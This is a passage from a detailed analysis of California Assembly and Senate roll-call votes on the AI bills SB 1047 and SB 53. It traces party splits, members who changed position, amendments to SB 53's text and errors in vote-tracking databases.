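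Democrats cast seven noes on SB 1047 but only three across the day's ten other disputed bills: Tina McKinnor on a transportation bill, Cottie Petrie-Norris on a housing bill and Jasmeet Bains on a tenancy bill. Of the seven who opposed SB 1047, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty and Luz Rivas voted aye on all ten others. Irwin voted aye on eight and cast no vote on two. Avelino Valencia voted aye on nine and had the clerk change an aye to "Not Voting" on the tenancy bill. Most of the seven thus voted reliably with their party on the other bills, so something specific to SB 1047 led them to vote no.

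General hostility to AI regulation is a poor explanation. One of the ten was AB 2655, Marc Berman's bill on deceptive AI-generated election content, and all seven voted for it. Irwin also wrote AB 2013, which required developers to publish information about the data they used to train AI systems. She had voted for SB 1047 in the privacy committee when the bill still contained the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. A yes vote in committee commits a member to very little, though, and Irwin may have voted that way to keep the bill moving during negotiations.

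The table gives the records, on the same ten bills, of the eight Republicans who did not vote no on SB 1047. These records show whether each was acting out of habit or by choice.

| Republican | SB 1047 | Ten other bills (ayes–noes–NVR) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathis | Aye | 0–9–1 |
| Waldron | Aye | 4–4–2 |
| Gallagher | NVR | 0–10–0 |
| Megan Dahle | NVR | 0–9–1 |
| Essayli | NVR | 0–9–1 |
| Chen | NVR | 1–5–4 |
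| Flora | NVR | 0–5–5 |
| Lackey | NVR | 1–4–5 |

Waldron crossed party lines several times that day, so her aye on SB 1047 was not unusual for her. Mathis's aye was more surprising because he did not vote aye on any of the other ten bills.

James Gallagher, Megan Dahle and Bill Essayli seem to have abstained on SB 1047 because they were reluctant to oppose it, or at least to be seen opposing it. All three were willing to vote no on other bills that afternoon. Gallagher, who led the Assembly's Republicans, voted no on all ten of the other bills. Essayli voted no on nine, although he has said that he saves his noes for strong political statements. The abstentions of Phillip Chen, Heath Flora and Tom Lackey are much weaker evidence of reluctance, because they also cast no vote on four or five of those bills.

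SB 1047 also drew less Republican opposition than usual, with nine Republican noes compared with an average of 12.5 for the ten bills. Only AB 2655, with eight, had fewer, and two others also had nine. The ten bills are a small sample from one afternoon near the end of a session, and Republicans disliked all of them. But Republicans disliked SB 1047 too, voting nine to two against it, so it is comparable in that respect.

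### The Senate's second vote

The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30–9–1. All nine Republicans voted this time, with Wilk voting aye and the other eight no. Those eight included Niello, Jones and Seyarto, who had each abstained in committee in the spring, and Alvarado-Gil, who had joined the party three weeks earlier. Of the 31 Democrats, 29 voted aye, Becker voted no and one did not vote.

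Compared with May, the bill lost two ayes, while the noes rose from one to nine and the missing votes fell from seven to one. If the May vote followed party lines, most of the change came from Republicans who had abstained in May and now voted no. The loss of two ayes would then be the net result of three senators moving away from the bill (Becker, Alvarado-Gil and the Democrat who did not vote) and one, Wilk, moving toward it.

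Wilk did not vote in the Judiciary Committee in April. He is the only Republican senator known by name to have moved in the bill's favor between the spring and August. He might have done so because the August text was softer, but it is impossible to tell from his votes.

Becker voted aye on SB 1047 in Appropriations in May but no at the end of August. In between, the bill gained compulsory audits and lost the limited duty exemption and the Frontier Model Division, so the changes do not show which part he objected to, or whether he objected to the text at all. Like Irwin, another of the eight Democrats who voted no in August, he wrote another AI bill that year. His SB 942, which Newsom signed that September, requires companies to offer a tool for detecting content their AI systems have generated and to give users the option of labeling such content visibly.

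### Errors in vote databases

Some online databases label past votes with a member's present party, so these party splits can come out wrong when rebuilt from them. For example, Open States' *Vote on SB 901* (2024), which covers a different bill, lists Alvarado-Gil as a Republican on 8 April 2024, four months before she changed party. It therefore reports three Democratic and two Republican ayes, when the correct split was four Democrats and one Republican.

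The same mistake may affect LegiScan's breakdown of the Governmental Organization vote on SB 1047. LegiScan's page shows the bill's status as of September 2024, after Alvarado-Gil changed parties. If she was one of the five senators it marks as Republican, the committee actually had 12 Democrats and four Republicans. The Republican split would then be 1–0–3 if she voted aye, or 2–0–2 if she did not vote, instead of 2–0–3. This matters because these are the only Republican ayes on the bill's merits that any party breakdown shows before August.

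For the Senate floor vote on 21 May, a database using her later party would count nine Republicans instead of eight. If she voted aye, it would also wrongly count her vote as a Republican aye. Taking parties from a list made at the time avoids these errors. The California State Senate (2024) prints every senator's party in its daily agenda, and the agendas for 8 May and 29 August date from before and after her switch.

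Vote-tracking sites label missing votes differently, and the labels are not evidence of where a member was. LegiScan lists the three Republicans who did not vote in the privacy committee as "Absent" and leaves its "Not Voting" column empty, while Open States lists the same three as "Other". FastDemocracy uses "Not Voting" for all 15 members with no vote on the Assembly floor, although two of them were at home sick.

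Open States also lists Ortega's party as "Unknown" in the privacy committee vote, so it shows seven Democratic ayes where LegiScan correctly shows eight. LegiScan labels SB 1047 a "Partisan Bill" based on its four sponsors, who were all Democrats. It already used that label in early July, when only two members had voted no.

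## The votes on SB 53 in 2025

The legislature took eleven roll calls on SB 53 between 25 March and 13 September 2025. Nobody voted no in the first seven, but there were 17 no votes in total across the last four. The bill had changed in the meantime. Until 8 July it protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster. From then on it also required companies to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, the duties it is now known for.

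Four rows in the table show only a total because LegiScan lists those votes without names.

| Vote | Version in print | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Governmental Organization, 25 Mar | 27 Feb | 10–0–1 | 3–0–1 |
| Senate Judiciary, 8 Apr | 27 Mar | 11–0–0 | 2–0–0 |
| Senate Appropriations, onto suspense file, 21 Apr | 27 Mar | total 6–0–1 | |
| Senate Appropriations, release, 23 May | 27 Mar | 5–0–0 | 1–0–1 |
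| Senate floor, 28 May | 23 May | 27–0–3 | 10–0–0 |
| Assembly Judiciary, 1 Jul | 23 May | 9–0–0 | 3–0–0 |
| *Safety duties added, 8 Jul* | | | |
| Assembly Privacy, 16 Jul | 8 Jul | 9–0–2 | 1–0–3 |
| Assembly Appropriations, release, 29 Aug | 17 Jul | total 11–1–3 | |
| Assembly Privacy, second vote, 11 Sep | 5 Sep | total 12–1–2 | |
| **Assembly floor, 12 Sep** | 5 Sep | **55–0–5** | **4–7–9** |
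| **Senate concurrence, 13 Sep** | 5 Sep | **total 29–8–3** | |

### How the text changed

Open States gives the dates of the bill's ten versions, and CalMatters reproduces the official digest of each. Together they show when each provision was added or removed. The table covers the versions from the first committee vote to the last floor vote.

| Version | Main changes | First roll call on it |
|---|---|---|
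| 27 Feb | Computing consortium and whistleblower protection | Senate Governmental Organization |
| 27 Mar | Consortium to dissolve once it has reported | Senate Judiciary |
| 23 May | Whistleblower protection covers contracts, and reports to a person with authority over the employee | Senate floor |
| 8 Jul | Safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports | Assembly Privacy |
| 17 Jul | Annual outside audits from 2030 | Assembly Appropriations |
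| 2 Sep | Audits removed | None |
| 5 Sep | Safety protocol becomes a "frontier AI framework"; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Assembly Privacy, second vote |

The early bill had two parts, and Wiener had included versions of both in SB 1047. One set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and startups. The consortium would only have written a plan, and only if the legislature later funded the work.

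The other part barred AI developers from punishing employees who reported a "critical risk" to the Attorney General or federal authorities. A critical risk was a foreseeable and material risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The March version of the bill applied these protections to companies that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power, and required those companies to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. It did not require any company to test a model, publish a safety plan or tell the state about an accident.

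Wiener added those duties through author's amendments on 8 July, three weeks after the governor's working group published its report. A committee accepts such amendments before it hears a bill, so no roll call records the change. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for its 16 July hearing shows that this version already had the law's three main duties: to publish a safety plan, to issue a report with each new model, and to report incidents. At this stage, incident reports would go to the Attorney General, and the duties would apply to every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. Violations would carry a civil penalty, but the text did not yet set an amount.

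The committee then made its own changes, which appeared in print on 17 July. It exempted developers with annual revenue under $100 million and added the 24-hour reporting deadline for imminent threats. Developers would have to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control, but the bill did not require them to have that ability. Starting in 2030, an outside auditor would have to check every year whether a company was following its own protocol. Staff said the late start would give the young auditing industry time to grow.

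The audit requirement lasted less than seven weeks. The Appropriations Committee passed the bill "as amended" on 29 August, and the next version, printed on 2 September, did not include the requirement. Neither chamber held a floor vote on it.

Three days later the Assembly amended the bill again. Incident reports would now go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the Attorney General. Companies would no longer publish their assessments of risks from using models internally, and would send the office confidential summaries instead. The Attorney General would no longer be able to update the bill's definitions, and cities and counties could not pass new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. The whistleblower section now covered fewer employees. By this version the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties was $500 million, five times the July figure. But the definition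 of catastrophic risk became broader, covering more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of more than 100.

The safety duties were already in the bill on 8 July, according to the digests, but the California Senate Rules Committee attributed them to the "Assembly Amendments of 9/5/25" in its analysis for the concurrence vote. The Senate's analysts were probably comparing the final text with the version the Senate passed in May, and so dated every change to the latest version.

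### Six votes on the first bill

Republicans cast 19 ayes and no noes on the early text in the five roll calls for which members' names are available. The only Republican to miss a vote was Megan Dahle, who missed two in committee and then voted aye on the floor. The senators' names come from the Senate Rules Committee's analysis, and the Assembly committee members' names come from Open States.

| Vote | Democrats voting aye | Republicans voting aye | No vote recorded |
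|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Governmental Organization | Archuleta, Ashby, Blakespear, Cervantes, Hurtado, Padilla, Richardson, Rubio, Wahab, Weber Pierson | Jones, Ochoa Bogh, Valladares | Dahle (R), Smallwood-Cuevas (D) |
| Senate Judiciary | Allen, Arreguín, Ashby, Caballero, Durazo, Laird, Stern, Umberg, Wahab, Weber Pierson, Wiener | Niello, Valladares | None |
| Senate Appropriations, release | Cabaldon, Caballero, Grayson, Richardson, Wahab | Seyarto | Dahle (R) |
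| Senate floor | Allen, Archuleta, Arreguín, Ashby, Becker, Blakespear, Cabaldon, Caballero, Cortese, Durazo, Gonzalez, Grayson, Hurtado, Laird, McGuire, McNerney, Menjivar, Padilla, Pérez, Richardson, Rubio, Smallwood-Cuevas, Stern, Umberg, Wahab, Weber Pierson, Wiener | Alvarado-Gil, Choi, Dahle, Grove, Jones, Niello, Ochoa Bogh, Seyarto, Strickland, Valladares | Cervantes, Limón, Reyes (all D) |
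| Assembly Judiciary | Bauer-Kahan, Bryan, Connolly, Harabedian, Kalra, Pacheco, Papan, Stefani, Zbur | Dixon, Macedo, Sanchez | None |

Open States' *Vote on SB 53* (2025) gives the party split for the Governmental Organization vote. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of SB 105, a budget bill, can be used to check the split on the Senate floor. The ten senators it lists as voting no are the chamber's ten Republicans, and all ten voted for SB 53 in May.

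No group had registered opposition to the bill when the Governmental Organization Committee heard it in March. In April the Judiciary Committee recommended it for the consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial bills that legislators pass together without debate. The Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file instead because of its cost.

The Assembly Judiciary Committee voted 12–0 for the bill on 1 July, five weeks after the Senate's vote and a week before Wiener added the safety duties, so it voted on the same text that the Senate had passed. It voted before the change because on 12 June the Assembly had reversed the original order and sent the bill to Judiciary before the privacy committee. Open States shows all three Republicans on the Judiciary Committee, Diane Dixon, Ali Macedo and Kate Sanchez, voting aye. The Senate's committees never voted on the safety duties either, since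 they finished their work on the bill in May.

### The fuller bill in Assembly committees

The privacy committee cast the first votes on the fuller bill on 16 July. According to Open States, Dixon was the only one of its four Republicans to vote aye, and Macedo, Carl DeMaio and Joe Patterson did not vote. Nine Democrats voted aye: Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Jacqui Irwin, Josh Lowenthal, Tina McKinnor, Liz Ortega, Gail Pellerin, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Chris Ward and Lori Wilson. With Dixon, that makes ten ayes, which confirms that the count of nine in the bill's history is an error.

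Two Democrats, Isaac Bryan and Buffy Wicks, also cast no vote. Both voted for the bill on the floor in September, and Bryan had voted for the earlier text two weeks before. Their missing votes probably had more to do with being absent that day than with their views on the bill.

The Appropriations Committee released SB 53 on 29 August by 11 votes to 1, with three members not voting. The no vote was the first against the bill. Patrick Ahrens was filling in for Gregg Hart. Wicks, who chaired the hearing, said that the committee had 261 Senate bills on its suspense file that morning, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). Because the committee had so many bills to settle in one session, the tally is weak evidence of what members thought of SB 53.

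The formal reason for the Appropriations hearing was the bill's cost. According to the Senate Rules Committee, the Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year and eight staff to handle incident reports and enforce the bill, and said it could not absorb that cost. The Government Operations Agency expected the CalCompute consortium to cost $2.5 million. These estimates were for the version of the bill that sent incident reports to the Attorney General.

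The Assembly rewrote the bill on 5 September and sent it back to the privacy committee. The legislature's last day was a week away, so Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry asked the Assembly to waive the usual notice for a hearing on 11 September, as CalMatters records. The committee passed the bill 12–1–2.

LegiScan gives no names for that vote. The committee had 11 Democrats and four Republicans in July, so if its membership was the same in September, at least one Republican was among the 12 ayes. That was most likely Dixon, who voted aye in July and again on the floor the day after the September committee vote. If she was the only Republican aye, all 11 Democrats voted aye, one of the other three Republicans voted no, and two did not vote.

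No Democrat voted against SB 53 in any roll call that lists names, so the single no votes on 29 August and 11 September probably came from Republicans.

### The Assembly floor, 12 September

The Assembly passed SB 53 late on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, with no vote recorded for 14 members. The California State Assembly's journal lists 20 members as opposing a procedural motion that afternoon. They are the whole Republican caucus, so comparing that list with the SB 53 roll call shows how each party voted.

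| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Aye | 55: every Democrat except the five with no vote recorded | 4: Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Johnson, Sanchez |
| No | None | 7: DeMaio, Ellis, Hadwick, Hoover, Macedo, Tangipa, Wallis |
| No vote recorded | 5: Bains, Gabriel, Jackson, McKinnor, Ramos | 9: Alanis, Castillo, Chen, Davies, Flora, Gallagher, Lackey, Joe Patterson, Ta |

Nearly all Democrats voted for the bill. Republicans split between voting for it, voting against it and not voting, and the largest group did not vote. Without the four Republican ayes, the bill would still have had 14 more votes than it needed in the final count.

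The journal also records at least ten other bills that passed in the same sitting although most Republicans who voted opposed them. They include a transit tax, three election bills, three budget bills and a bill on license plate readers. Dixon, Gonzalez and Sanchez voted no on all ten. Natasha Johnson voted no on eight, voted aye on one of the budget bills and did not vote on the tenth. None of the four regularly sided with Democrats that day, so they probably supported SB 53 for reasons particular to the bill.

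The nine Republicans who did not vote on SB 53 were almost as consistent on those ten bills. Out of 90 possible votes, they voted no 81 times and aye once, and did not vote eight times. Laurie Davies, Tom Lackey, Joe Patterson and Tri Ta opposed all ten bills. Heath Flora opposed the fewest, with seven. Since these members were willing to vote no in public, their not voting on SB 53 suggests that they objected to it less strongly, or at least were reluctant to be on record against it.

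Republicans also let SB 53 reach the floor without objecting, which suggests that their opposition was mild. The Assembly suspended a rule by unanimous consent to take up the bill that night, and a single objection would have forced a recorded vote on the suspension. Flora objected that afternoon when Aguiar-Curry asked to suspend the same rule for two budget bills, and again after midnight when she asked to suspend it for five Senate bills. All 20 Republicans voted against her motion both times. However, the consent for SB 53 also covered SB 451, an uncontested gambling bill, so Republicans may simply have let a group of bills through.

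It is harder to tell why five Democrats did not vote. On the same ten bills, Jesse Gabriel voted aye every time, while Corey Jackson and McKinnor each voted aye on nine and missed one. Jasmeet Bains cast two noes and missed three votes, and James Ramos cast one no and missed two. Bains and Ramos broke with their party on other bills that day, so reluctance is a more plausible explanation for them. McKinnor had voted for SB 53 in committee in July and also missed the floor vote just before the one on SB 53, so she may well have been out of the room.

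### Macedo's three votes

Macedo is the only Assembly member known by name to have voted both for and against SB 53. She sat on both policy committees. She voted aye in Judiciary on 1 July, did not vote in the privacy committee on 16 July, and voted no on the floor on 12 September.

The bill gained its safety duties between her first and second votes. They are the most likely reason she withdrew her support, since the whistleblower and computing provisions she had voted for were still there. But two of the three other Republicans on the privacy committee also withheld their votes, so she may have been acting with them, or she may have been responding to business groups, which had begun to oppose the bill.

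The audits do not explain her final vote. They were among the amendments before the committee when she abstained, but they had been removed by the time she voted no on the floor. DeMaio also abstained in committee in July and voted no on the floor in September.

Dixon and Sanchez had joined their fellow Republican Macedo in voting for the early text, and both still voted for the final bill after the new duties were added. Dixon also voted aye on 16 July, when the motion included the audits.

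### The Senate's vote on the final text

The Senate voted 29–8–3 on 13 September to accept the Assembly's changes. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) and LegiScan both give the total without names. The bill's history cites page 3039 of the Senate's journal for the vote. The totals still show how far the Senate had shifted since May.

Thirty-seven senators voted aye in May and 29 in September, so at least eight of the original supporters did not vote for the bill in September. The number could be as high as 11 if the three Democrats who missed the May vote (Sabrina Cervantes, Monique Limón and Eloise Gómez Reyes) all voted aye in September. Every other senator had voted aye in May, so at least five of the eight noes in September came from senators who had supported the earlier text.

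The Senate's other votes that day make it very likely that SB 53 passed along party lines. At least five other bills passed by the same 29–8 vote, including public financing of campaigns, a workers' rights bill and Wiener's transit tax. In the Assembly, every Republican and no Democrat had voted against the transit tax. SB 53 drew 37 votes in total, as did at least six uncontested bills, so the three senators who didn't vote were probably away.

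A chamber of 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans produces 29–8–3 on a party-line vote if one Democrat and two Republicans are absent. In that case the eight noes came from among these ten Republicans:

- Marie Alvarado-Gil
- Steven Choi
- Megan Dahle
- Shannon Grove
- Brian Jones
- Roger Niello
- Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh
- Kelly Seyarto
- Tony Strickland
- Suzette Valladares

All ten had voted aye in May, so the eight would have reversed their votes, and none of the ten would have voted for the final text. The split could be slightly different. For example, one Republican aye and a second absent Democrat would give the same total.

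Senators had little time to review the final bill because they voted the day after the Assembly's late-night vote. The analysis prepared for them described the safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting that the Assembly had added, but it also quoted an outdated statement from Wiener's office that companies would report incidents to the Attorney General. Concurrence is also a single yes-or-no vote on all the changes, so a senator who still liked the whistleblower protections but disliked the new duties could not vote on them separately.

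### Why 37–0 was not a vote for the law

The Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53 in May, when the bill had none of the final law's requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports. The vote therefore doesn't show unanimous bipartisan support for California's frontier AI law. When the Senate later voted on a version with those requirements, eight senators voted no.

Official documents and databases make it easy to mistake votes on a bill's old text for votes on its new text, because a bill keeps its number and its earlier votes when the text changes. The privacy committee's July analysis had "SENATE VOTE: 37-0" at the top, above a description of duties that Wiener had added eight days earlier. It also mentioned the 12–0 vote in Assembly Judiciary, which was on the old text too.

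The bill's title also changed, from "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers" in the July analysis to "Artificial intelligence models: large developers" by September. LegiScan shows the May vote on a page with the final title and a summary of the final law, so a reader who sees only that page can't tell that senators had voted on a much smaller bill.

Citing the 37–0 vote also hides how the parties divided on the final text. In May, every Republican senator voted aye and three Democrats did not vote, which makes Republicans look slightly more supportive of the law than Democrats. On the final text, only four of the 20 Assembly Republicans voted aye, and probably no Senate Republicans did.

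The May vote does show support for the parts of the law that were already in the bill. All ten Republican senators voted to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and to protect AI company employees who warned of risks to more than 100 people. They were therefore at least willing to pass a bill that treated such risks as possible. Both provisions are in the law, though the Assembly later narrowed the group of employees covered. A correct citation would say that the Senate passed an early version of SB 53, limited to whistleblowers and CalCompute, by 37–0, and approved the final version by 29–8.

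## Members who changed position between the two bills

Of the 55 Assembly members in office for the final votes on both bills, 17 took a different position on SB 53 than on SB 1047. Fourteen moved toward support and three moved away from it, but nobody who had voted for SB 1047 voted against SB 53. The ayes rose from 48 to 59. Returning members accounted for six of the 11 additional ayes, and the replacement of departing members accounted for the other five.

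### The 55 returning Assembly members

The table compares the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) with the one in its journal for 12 September 2025.

| Vote on SB 1047 | Aye on SB 53 | No on SB 53 | NVR on SB 53 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aye | 31 | 0 | 3 | 34 |
| No | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| NVR | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| **Total** | **40** | **2** | **13** | **55** |

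These are the members in each group:

| SB 1047, then SB 53 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Aye, aye | 31: Addis, Aguiar-Curry, Alvarez, Arambula, Bauer-Kahan, Bennett, Berman, Bonta, Bryan, Calderon, Juan Carrillo, Connolly, Mike Fong, Gipson, Haney, Hart, Kalra, Lee, Lowenthal, Muratsuchi, Pacheco, Papan, Pellerin, Robert Rivas, Rubio, Schiavo, Soria, Ward, Wicks, Wilson, Zbur | None |
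| Aye, NVR | 3: Gabriel, McKinnor, Ramos | None |
| No, aye | 3: Irwin, Petrie-Norris, Valencia | 2: Dixon, Sanchez |
| No, NVR | 1: Bains | 4: Alanis, Davies, Joe Patterson, Ta |
| No, no | None | 2: Hoover, Wallis |
| NVR, aye | 4: Boerner, Stephanie Nguyen, Ortega, Quirk-Silva | None |
| NVR, NVR | 1: Jackson | 4: Chen, Flora, Gallagher, Lackey |

Five of the 14 members who moved toward the bill went from voting no to not voting (NVR), which did not help it pass. The other nine each added an aye. Three former supporters did not vote, so the net gain was six ayes.

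Of the nine returning Democrats who had not voted for SB 1047, seven voted for SB 53. That is roughly what one would expect on almost any Democratic bill, because Democrats so rarely withhold an aye that one who opposed or sat out a bill will probably vote for the next one. Their failure to support SB 1047 in 2024 was more unusual, so an explanation of these switches mainly has to identify what SB 1047 had that SB 53 lacked.

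Republicans usually vote no on contested Democratic bills. Of the eight returning Republicans who had opposed SB 1047, only two opposed SB 53. Most of the eight voted no on other Democratic bills that same night, so their shift is harder to attribute to habit.

### The five who went from no to aye

Jacqui Irwin and Cottie Petrie-Norris, both Democrats, voted for SB 53, but greater party loyalty alone does not explain their votes. On the same night, they were among nine Democrats who voted against SB 274, a bill on license plate readers that passed 41–29, with no votes to spare. They were therefore still willing to oppose a technology bill that most of their party supported, even when the vote was close.

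Democrats Damon Connolly, Esmeralda Soria and Chris Ward voted for both of Wiener's AI bills but against SB 295, a bill on pricing algorithms that failed that night.

The evidence on Avelino Valencia, the third Democrat in this group, is more limited. He voted for SB 274, and no named committee vote shows his view of SB 53 before it reached the floor.

The two Republicans who switched to supporting SB 53, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, are more surprising because they cross party lines less often than Josh Hoover and Greg Wallis, who opposed both AI bills. The table compares the four members. Its last column covers 11 other bills from the day of the SB 1047 vote that each drew at least eight Republican noes.

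| Republican | SB 1047 | SB 53 | 11 other bills in 2024 (ayes–noes–NVR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon | No | Aye | 0–11–0 |
| Sanchez | No | Aye | 0–11–0 |
| Hoover | No | No | 1–6–4 |
| Wallis | No | No | 2–5–4 |

The pattern held in 2025, when Wallis voted with the Democrats on two budget bills, AB 144 and AB 149, on the afternoon before the SB 53 vote, while Dixon and Sanchez opposed both. Later that day, 71 members voted for AB 154, a budget bill on greenhouse gases, and only Dixon voted against it. Since she was willing to vote no alone, her aye on SB 53 is good evidence that she found the bill acceptable.

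Dixon and Sanchez had also both voted for the early text of SB 53 in the Judiciary Committee, as had only one other Republican. Two of those three supported the final bill, compared with two of the other 17 Republicans. Having backed a bill once may make it easier to back it again, or these members may have liked the idea more from the start. Three people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

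### Switches that involve a missing vote

In 12 of the 17 switches, the member had no vote recorded on one of the two bills, and at least two of those 12 probably reflect an absence rather than a change of mind.

Liz Ortega almost certainly supported both bills. She was out sick for the SB 1047 floor vote, but she voted for both bills in committee and for SB 53 on the floor.

Tina McKinnor's apparent move away from the bill is just as doubtful. She missed three votes in a row, on the bill before SB 53, on SB 53 itself, and on AB 531, so she was probably out of the chamber and did not add her votes afterwards.

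Without Ortega and McKinnor, 15 switches remain, 13 toward the bill and two away from it.

The two members are Jesse Gabriel and James Ramos, both Democrats. Neither has a recorded vote on SB 53, but both have votes on the bills just before and just after it, and Gabriel had presented AB 154 to the chamber shortly before. They may have added some of those votes late, but they did not add one on SB 53. Ramos voted against SB 274, so reluctance is a more plausible explanation for him than for Gabriel.

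Among the Republicans who went from a no on SB 1047 to no vote recorded on SB 53, Laurie Davies, Joe Patterson and Tri Ta voted on both neighboring bills, SB 451 and AB 531. Juan Alanis voted on SB 451 but has no vote on AB 531, so he may have been absent for SB 53. Jasmeet Bains, the only Democrat to go from no to no vote recorded, voted on both neighboring bills.

Boerner, Nguyen and Quirk-Silva were at the Capitol on the day of the SB 1047 vote, so their move from "no vote recorded" to aye is more likely than Ortega's to mean that they saw the two bills differently.

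Corey Jackson is the only Democrat with no vote on either bill. He voted on the neighboring bills both times, so two accidental absences are unlikely. The four Republicans who voted on neither bill are Phillip Chen, Heath Flora, James Gallagher and Tom Lackey. Gallagher, speaking about Democratic bills in general and not these two, said his members abstain because they may like a bill's goal but not its wording. That would fit a member who twice declined to take a side.

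### Who left and who arrived

Twenty-four of the 79 members who could have voted on SB 1047 had left the Assembly by September 2025, and 25 new members had arrived. The numbers differ because one seat was vacant in 2024.

| Position | Left: vote on SB 1047 | New: vote on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Aye | 12 Democrats: Friedman, Eduardo Garcia, Grayson, Holden, Jones-Sawyer, Maienschein, Rendon, Reyes, Santiago, Ting, Weber, Wood; 2 Republicans: Mathis, Waldron | 17 Democrats: Ahrens, Ávila Farías, Caloza, Elhawary, Robert Garcia, Mark González, Harabedian, Krell, Patel, Ransom, Celeste Rodriguez, Michelle Rodriguez, Rogers, Schultz, Sharp-Collins, Solache, Stefani; 2 Republicans: Jeff Gonzalez, Johnson |
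| No | 3 Democrats: Low, McCarty, Luz Rivas; 1 Republican: Jim Patterson | 5 Republicans: DeMaio, Ellis, Hadwick, Macedo, Tangipa |
| NVR | 4 Democrats: Wendy Carrillo, Cervantes, Freddie Rodriguez, Villapudua; 2 Republicans: Megan Dahle, Essayli | 1 Republican: Castillo |

The next table separates the effect of this turnover from the effect of returning members changing position.

| | SB 1047 | Change among returning members | Change from turnover | SB 53 |
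|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayes | 48 | +6 | +5 | 59 |
| Noes | 16 | −10 | +1 | 7 |
| NVR | 15 | +4 | −5 | 14 |

Democratic opposition disappeared partly because three of the seven Democrats who voted against SB 1047 had left the Assembly. Of the other four, three voted for SB 53 and one, Bains, did not vote. All 17 new Democrats voted for SB 53.

Among Republicans, turnover instead made the opposition look more stable than it was. Nine Republicans voted no on SB 1047 and seven on SB 53, but only two voted no on both. The other five noes on SB 53 came from new members.

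Five of the eight new Republicans voted no, compared with two of the 12 returning ones. If the seven noes had been distributed at random among the 20 Republicans, five or more would have come from new members only about 5 percent of the time. That is suggestive, but far from conclusive in a group this small. Most returning Republicans voted no repeatedly on other bills that day, so the difference isn't simply a general reluctance to vote no. Perhaps some were reluctant to oppose a softer version of a bill they had already opposed, while new members had no earlier vote to compare it with.

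The three Republicans who voted for the final text of SB 1047, Assembly members Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron and Senator Scott Wilk, had left the Legislature before the final votes on SB 53, so no Republican voted for the final text of both bills. The four Republican votes for SB 53 came from two members who had opposed SB 1047 and two new members.

### Shared surnames

Matching the two roll calls by surname alone wrongly shows some members as switching and others as keeping their position. The journal adds a first name or initial only when two sitting members share a surname, so it can print the same member's name differently from one session to the next.

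- **Garcia:** Eduardo Garcia voted for SB 1047 and left. Robert Garcia, a new member, voted for SB 53. The journals print both as "Garcia", which makes them look like one consistent supporter.
- **Dahle:** Megan Dahle did not vote on SB 1047 in the Assembly and then moved to the Senate. Brian Dahle was a senator in 2024 and voted no on concurrence. Someone comparing Senate votes by surname would conclude that one Senator Dahle had opposed SB 1047 and then voted for SB 53 in May 2025.
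- **Nguyen:** Stephanie Nguyen, an Assembly Democrat, did not vote on SB 1047 and voted for SB 53. Janet Nguyen, a Republican senator, voted against SB 1047 and had left by 2025. The 2024 journal even has Stephanie Nguyen presenting SB 1407, a bill by Senator Nguyen.
- **Rodriguez:** Freddie Rodriguez did not vote on SB 1047. Celeste Rodriguez and Michelle Rodriguez, who voted for SB 53, are both new.
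- **Patterson and Carrillo:** Each name belonged to two Assembly members in 2024 and one in 2025. The remaining members are Joe Patterson and Juan Carrillo.

The reverse problem also occurs. Akilah Weber, who voted for SB 1047 in the Assembly, appears in Senate records as Weber Pierson.

### The Senate

The Senate's concurrence vote totals were similar, at 30–9–1 on SB 1047 and 29–8–3 on SB 53, although 13 of the 40 senators were new by September 2025. Of the 27 who remained, 21 were Democrats and six were Republicans.

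The California State Senate and LegiScan give no names for the SB 53 concurrence vote, so the last column below is inferred from an assumed party-line vote with one Democrat and two Republicans absent. The table also includes the May vote on the early text for comparison.

| Returning senators | SB 1047 concurrence, Aug 2024 | SB 53 early text, May 2025 | SB 53 concurrence, Sept 2025 (inferred) |
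|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Becker (D) | No | Aye | Aye, unless absent |
| 20 other Democrats: Allen, Archuleta, Ashby, Blakespear, Caballero, Cortese, Durazo, Lena Gonzalez, Hurtado, Laird, Limón, McGuire, Menjivar, Padilla, Rubio, Smallwood-Cuevas, Stern, Umberg, Wahab, Wiener | At least 19 ayes, at most one NVR | 19 ayes; Limón NVR | At least 19 ayes, at most one NVR |
| 6 Republicans: Alvarado-Gil, Grove, Jones, Niello, Ochoa Bogh, Seyarto | 6 noes | 6 ayes | At least four noes, at most two NVRs |

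Becker is the senator most likely to have switched from no on SB 1047 to aye on SB 53. Like Irwin, he supported SB 1047 in committee, according to Open States, but opposed the final text. His aye on SB 53, however, is only probable.

The six returning Republicans probably did not change their minds about frontier AI regulation, since the version of SB 53 they supported in May 2025 had no safety duties. Comparing only their August 2024 and May 2025 votes would make all six appear to have changed position.

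Five other legislators voted on SB 1047 in the Assembly and on SB 53 in the Senate. They belong in a separate list because the two chambers did not vote on the same texts at the same stages.

| Member | SB 1047, Assembly floor | SB 53 early text, Senate floor |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrina Cervantes (D) | NVR, out sick | NVR |
| Megan Dahle (R) | NVR | Aye |
| Tim Grayson (D) | Aye | Aye |
| Eloise Gómez Reyes (D) | Aye | NVR |
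| Akilah Weber Pierson (D) | Aye | Aye |

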